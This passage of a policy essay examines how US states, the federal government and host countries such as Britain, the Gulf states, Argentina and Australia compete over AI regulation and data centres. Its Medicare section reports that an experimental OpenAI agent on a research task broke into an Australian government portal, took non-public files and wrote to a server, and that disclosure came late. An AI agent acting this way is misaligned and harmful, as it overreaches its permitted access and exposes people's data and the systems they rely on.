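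OpenAI now calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into a national standard. The company's June 2026 blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In July, Lehane (2026) used *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* to ask states to keep to a few shared elements and to warn against a patchwork that would be hard to enforce and expensive for start-ups.

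The company's president, Greg Brockman, has meanwhile helped to fund a political group that campaigns for federal law to override state laws (Stan 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Both efforts would lead to a single national rulebook. Whether it would be stricter than the state laws depends on Congress. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state ones would help the companies more than leaving California would.

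So far, states have copied each other's laws and made them stricter. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, which share core requirements for published frameworks and incident reports. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added checks. This resembles the spread of California's car-exhaust limits more than a race to the bottom.

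### A federal review without published rules

The Trump administration opposes most AI regulation. On 19 November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). By then, his officials had been deciding for months who could use the newest American models.

Executive Order 14409, issued in June, directed officials to develop a framework for testing the most capable models, with a focus on hacking. Lehane wrote in July that the government was already testing models before it had finished the framework, and that neither an "undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would make a coherent system. Officials hoped to finish the framework by early August, but Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that they still had not published it in mid-October, and calls the arrangement a "de facto"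 licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that mattered greatly to AISI that autumn.

The federal government has used its leverage as host more forcefully than California has. It has a selfish reason to be strict, because the United States would be among the main victims if its enemies obtained models that can find software flaws.

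California publishes its rules, but they require little of companies. The federal government can in practice hold back a release, but a company has no public rule to appeal to, and the public cannot tell whether officials based their decision on the model's danger or on its maker's friends in the White House. Because the tests are secret, officials can also relax them to compete with China without anyone outside noticing.

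### What does a country gain by giving up safeguards?

The argument for overriding state laws assumes that less oversight would help America stay ahead. Vice President JD Vance made the same case at a 2025 summit in Paris, where he said excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and asks whether dropping safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that it does so only if three things are true.

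The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country has accepted a lasting loss of protection in return for a few months' advantage.

Abiri questions whether safeguards slow companies down much, arguing that clear rules often help firms by reducing uncertainty about liability. Much of the research he relies on is about pollution rules, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness.

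Contrary to the third claim, Abiri expects that being ahead without safeguards would make a country less safe. In the near term, deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, models could help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually companies racing each other might release systems that nobody can control. These dangers would reach the country that deregulated as well as its rivals.

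If Abiri is right on all three points, countries are not in the trap his title suggests, which is like the one in the worked example. A country would do better with safeguards whatever China did, and could adopt them alone. Governments would be deregulating by mistake, or because, as he also argues, companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

Defenders of speed can reply that a short lead may matter a lot if AI is speeding up AI research. A lab that is six months ahead could use its models to build better ones and widen the gap, even if past leads disappeared. Lehane's September post gives this some support, reporting that OpenAI's agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, since two models that score near the top of a test look similar even if one is much more capable. And if dangerous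 abilities spread as fast as Abiri says, American safeguards cannot stop people from using foreign models that lack them.

This reply is strong against rules that would delay a lab for months, but much weaker against SB 53. The frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 requires take up the time of lawyers and safety staff but hardly delay a training run. Some safeguards also help a lab keep its lead. A lab that cannot contain its models in a test network may also be unable to stop thieves from getting in, and a rival that stole a model would catch up at once.

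The two arguments conflict over California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, which would limit research that might make a short lead permanent. Unlike New York's registration requirement, the cap would also govern how a company works, so a lab might escape it by moving that research to another state. If the legislature adopts the cap, labs will have a much stronger reason to leave California than SB 53 gave them.

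## Data centres: the Gulf states, Argentina, Australia and a paused British project

A lab's researchers may refuse to leave California, but its computers can run almost anywhere with enough electricity. Bids for data centres threaten oversight more if the companies building them want looser safety rules than if they mostly want cheap power.

### What data-centre companies ask for

In April 2026 MPs asked three witnesses from the industry how well Britain was placed to build for AI. Their answers, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), were mostly about electricity. Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, which builds and runs data centres in Britain, said the main constraints were the price of energy, the wait for a grid connection, and copyright law. Matthew Evans of the trade association techUK gave the same three. When an MP asked which policies would speed up construction,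 Evans chose those on energy prices and grid connections.

Hasell said that energy makes up half of a customer's costs in a British data centre, compared with 15 per cent in the United States. Evans quoted estimates from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, of the yearly energy bill for a 100-megawatt data centre.

| Country | Energy bill per year |
|---|---|
| Britain | £220 million |
| France | £156 million |
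| Sweden | £67 million |
| United States | £55 million |

The gap in power costs between Britain and the United States is £165 million a year, or about £450,000 a day. The largest fine under California's frontier law, $1 million, is less than two days of that gap, so a company comparing the two countries would hardly notice the cost of a similar law. A law that could delay a model for weeks might affect its decision, especially between places with similar power prices, such as Sweden and the United States.

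Investors also want to know when the power will arrive. A medium-sized, 36-megawatt data centre costs about £500 million excluding computers, according to Hasell, and the developer often starts work before it has a customer. The local network operator had told Kao to expect the next instalment of power for its Harlow site in 2037. Microsoft was planning a site in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033.

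Copyright is the only legal rule on the industry's list. Hasell explained that companies can train models anywhere, so they go where power is cheap and the law lets them copy the text they need. Being near users matters more for running a finished model, because distance delays the answers. Joshua Reynolds, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether relaxing copyright would put Britain in a race to the bottom. Hasell replied that it was a choice about what the country wanted to attract.

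This is regulatory competition over rules that affect the income of writers and musicians, and it shows that investors ask for softer rules when existing ones get in their way. Neither Hasell nor Evans listed safety rules among the main obstacles, but Britain had no frontier-model safety law for them to complain about.

### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. It would let OpenAI's models run on computers in Britain for customers such as public services and banks. OpenAI committed only to "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Nscale named only one site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, where nobody had applied for planning permission or started building, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

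OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy".

The complaint about energy is credible. British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as American, and requests to join the grid tripled from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). A company can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a grid connection takes three to eight years. However, British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so energy prices better explain why Stargate UK was a marginal investment than why OpenAI paused it in April.

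OpenAI chiefly meant copyright when it referred to "regulation". The government had planned to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea. In late March, about two weeks before the pause, ministers adopted a holding position that did not open those works to AI training. The Next Web argues that a data centre in Britain would bring OpenAI under British jurisdiction, so a strict copyright law could later expose it to costs it does not face at home.

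This reason fits the project poorly, since Stargate UK was mainly for running models, and Hasell told MPs that copyright law did not restrict that work. Hugh Milward of Microsoft disagreed. He argued that limits on copying text also affect companies that adapt and run models, because both require computers to read data. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory excuse "laughable", because other European countries had similar copyright problems. OpenAI is also helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, although Australians are still arguing about whether to relax their copyright law for AI, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports.

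OpenAI's finances are another possible cause. It had just raised $122 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies in that position tend to cut open-ended commitments. Bill McCluggage, once the government's deputy chief information officer, told Computer Weekly that the worries about energy and copyright were "real enough" but unlikely to be the whole story. He mentioned the share sale and the fragile supply of advanced chips, and suggested that OpenAI might be pressing ministers for clearer support. Pausing would have been an inexpensive way to do that, since OpenAI had built nothing it would have to abandon.

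No published explanation of the pause mentions safety tests. The critics and the company disagree about how much power, copyright and money each mattered, but no combination of them would give ministers much reason to soften AI safety rules to win the project back. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, argued that a broad AI bill would help attract data centres by giving investors certainty.

A second British project soon lost a customer. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity from Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, but pulled out in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The date for grid power at the site had slipped to the 2030s, Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, though Nscale said it was still committed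 to building there.

### Chips for the Gulf

Unlike Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy, empty land and state funds that can pay for construction. But they lack advanced chips, which American companies design and the American government licenses for export. The most important negotiation over Gulf data centres has therefore been between the hosts and Washington.

In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about three times the 1.6 gigawatts that the committee's chair gave for all of Britain's data centres. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt section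 of the campus whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and agreed to bring their national security rules closer to American ones so that the chips would not end up elsewhere.

Saudi Arabia created its own company, Humain, in the same month. Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and planned about 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

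In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of the two companies, with what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements. These conditions address a specific American fear that China will obtain the chips or rent time on them.

Washington can use the conditions to learn where the chips are and who uses them, but not whether the models are safe. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, either company's 35,000 licensed chips can do 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, either company could train a model that passes 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the laws of California and New York begin to apply, in about 33 days.

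Who checks a model in a Gulf data centre depends on who developed it. If OpenAI runs a model in Abu Dhabi, the model has already undergone whatever tests OpenAI and American officials carried out in the United States. But G42 or Humain could train its own model, and Emirati and Saudi institutions already produce language models such as Falcon and ALLaM. The announced export conditions do not require anyone to test such a model for dangerous abilities, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had a law on frontier models when the deals were made. If the company sold the model in New York or Europe, it might have legal obligations there.

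Saudi Arabia has also offered to give up some legal control. In April 2025, its technology regulator consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow data centres in the kingdom to operate partly under foreign law. One type of hub would serve only a foreign government, much like an embassy for data. In another, an ordinary cloud company could store its customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders.

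This arrangement could give a European hospital or bank stronger protection than Saudi law. It is less reassuring for AI safety, because few countries have any law on frontier models. A Saudi inspector who wanted to know what a foreign customer was training might have to ask a foreign court whose country has no rule on the subject.

There is little evidence that the Gulf bids weakened supervision at home, because these governments did not supervise frontier models before they bid. The clearer change was in American policy. In the same week as Trump's visit, his administration scrapped a rule, written under Joe Biden and due to take effect within days, that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It replaced this general limit with deals negotiated country by country. Officials called the rule too complicated and feared that it would push friendly countries towards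 Chinese suppliers. The Emirates' promised spending in the United States may also have influenced the decision.

Investors in the Gulf sites face another risk that investors in Newcastle would not. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that Iranian authorities had explicitly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### Argentina offers no regulation

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, openly presents the absence of rules as a reason for AI companies to come to the country. In a June 2026 article for the *Financial Times*, he promised the industry the world's most attractive legal and tax framework, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). La Capital's *Milei promueve el desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial en Argentina* (2026) reports that he wanted a special legal regime for the industry and promised to keep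 AI unregulated.

According to Envisioning's *AI Regulation Haven* (2026), a short glossary entry, Argentina would exempt AI from regulation under the proposal, create a form of company with no human in charge, and let shareholders choose which country's company law governs them.

The second part has drawn the most attention. A company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and a court can also hold its directors responsible. The government's bill would give legal personality to AI itself, which technology analysts called a leap into the void, according to Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*. A person harmed by an AI-run company could sue it but might find that it had no money and no director to hold responsible. El Día's *Milei y una Argentina sin regulaciones para la IA* (2026) summarises a *New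 York Times* report that also raised concerns about legal liability, along with pressure on natural resources and political disinformation. The law could address the liability problem by requiring such companies to carry insurance or name a human guarantor.

The plan was still a bill when Culshaw wrote in late September. Argentina had already enacted a different incentive in 2024, an investment law that has little to do with AI. It gives 30 years of stable tax, customs and currency rules to approved projects worth more than $200 million. In October 2025 OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts that would use this scheme, with a possible investment of $25 billion.

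The letter came eight months before Milei's article, so the 2026 proposals did not cause it, although he had been promising technology companies light regulation since 2024. The letter also did not commit anyone to build anything. Stargate UK began with similarly tentative wording, and OpenAI paused it seven months later.

The older incentive probably appeals more to an investor. Argentina has repeatedly defaulted on its debts and restricted the movement of currency, which alarms companies that must spend billions before they earn anything. A 30-year guarantee addresses that fear. A president's promise not to regulate lasts only while that president is in office, and AS/COA's *What Argentina Needs to Fulfill its AI Ambitions* argues that investors and consumers need a different kind of promise.

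Argentina gives up little by the standards of the worked example, since a model trained in Patagonia could do most of its harm elsewhere. The bill would affect oversight mainly by discouraging Argentina from ever creating any. If companies register there but work in other countries, Argentina would resemble a country with a lenient ship register, and the countries where those companies sell would have to do the checking.

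### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including tests before release, human oversight and record-keeping. Husic left the post in May 2025. That December the government published a National AI Plan that omitted the guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators on gaps.

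The plan also aimed to attract data centres. The Straits Times reports that Australia has promoted itself as a prime location, with plenty of renewable energy and uninhabited land. The week the plan appeared, OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced a A$7 billion data centre in western Sydney.

Australia had a reason to drop its guardrails other than attracting investment, although the timing suggests a link. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, had urged ministers to pause the guardrails until they had checked whether existing laws already covered the risks. It was concerned about the cost to the whole economy, most of which uses AI without hosting any. No published evidence shows that OpenAI or any other investor made its plans conditional on the decision. The hosting bid may have strengthened the case for a lighter plan without being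 its main cause.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. OpenAI was using an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, for internal training and evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), it had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to reach private data at a health statistics institute. It then got into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records.

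Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the affair, compiled from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
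| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, at least 29 of them after its own staff had recorded it. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. Australia was also slow, but it could not have acted before it knew. OpenAI's plans for a data centre in Sydney evidently did not give the government a quicker channel to the company than any member of the public had.

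OpenAI's Jason Kwon, who had opposed California's first frontier AI bill, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October. White's IAPP news report, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, covers the apology and OpenAI's new security measures.

### Announced, but not enacted

On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards and a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke their safety duties, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

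The headlines made these measures sound closer to law than they were.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies | Announced, with AI safety legislation expected in 2027 |
| Compulsory reports of security breaches | Announced, but the review only asks officials to consider a rule and sets no start date |
| Independent checks of frontier models | Announced, with the AI Safety Institute to carry them out |
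| Crime of failing to prevent harm by one's own model | One option for officials to consider |

The last measure would apply to a developer that did not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. It would close a possible gap in existing law. Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law.

The breach strengthened an existing case for the policy and made the risk concrete. Information Age writes that it gave the government "more fuel" to legislate. In the worked example, a host has a reason to be strict when the harm falls on its own people, and here the victim was an agency that nearly every Australian uses. The government also had to protect the hosting bid, because many Australians already objected to data centres' energy use. Albanese argued that "social licence", meaning public acceptance,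 was critical to gaining the benefits of AI. If voters will tolerate data centres only under a strict regulator, supervision helps to attract investment.

But Australia is still trying to attract AI labs. The review that recommends officials consider compulsory reports also recommends that the government encourage frontier labs to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. The institute that would check their models is part of the industry department. If that department also leads the effort to attract the labs, it will have the same conflict of interest that Ireland's central bank faced. In that case, a separate regulator would help only if it could act on the institute's findings without the department's approval.

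A lack of expertise is another obstacle. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test these models would come from. Australia could end up with the legal right to see models, which Britain's institute lacks, but without the skilled testers that the institute has.

### What a host could check

A government with a large data centre on its territory could supervise it in three ways, whatever the nationality of the company using it.

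The government could require cloud companies to report which customers rent very large amounts of computing, and when one of them starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A similar US order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report such runs and any computing cluster above a certain size. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

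Inspectors could check the reports on site by counting the chips, comparing electricity use with the computing hours the operator claims to have sold, and examining the defences against model theft. To judge a model's behaviour, they would also need access to the model itself, which a host could make a condition of running it there.

A host country could also reserve the power to stop a computing job or close a site, through the operator's licence or grid connection. This power would be most useful during training, since a company that loses a one-gigawatt site may have nowhere else to finish the run. It would be much less useful against a finished model, because the company could copy the model to another country within hours, while local hospitals and businesses that depended on the site would lose service.

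None of the hosts described here uses these powers to check the safety of models. The closest thing to a reporting system is the American licence for chips in the Gulf, under which the exporter does the supervising. The European Union makes data centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy use every year, so officials can learn how much power a site draws but not what it is computing. Australia's AI laws could include stricter oversight of data centres from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

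Even a strict host would probably have missed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. It was one run among billions, and OpenAI itself took weeks to find it. Inspecting data centres helps with large training runs, which are few and use a lot of power. For misbehaving agents, requiring developers to report incidents quickly would do more, wherever their computers are.

A host that wants powers over a data centre should write them into law or the permit before construction starts, although the investor can also go elsewhere most easily at that stage. Britain's experience suggests that a host with costly electricity has the least bargaining power then. A host with cheap electricity and a grid connection ready to use could ask for reports and inspections with little risk of losing the project, since these would add almost nothing to the cost of the site.
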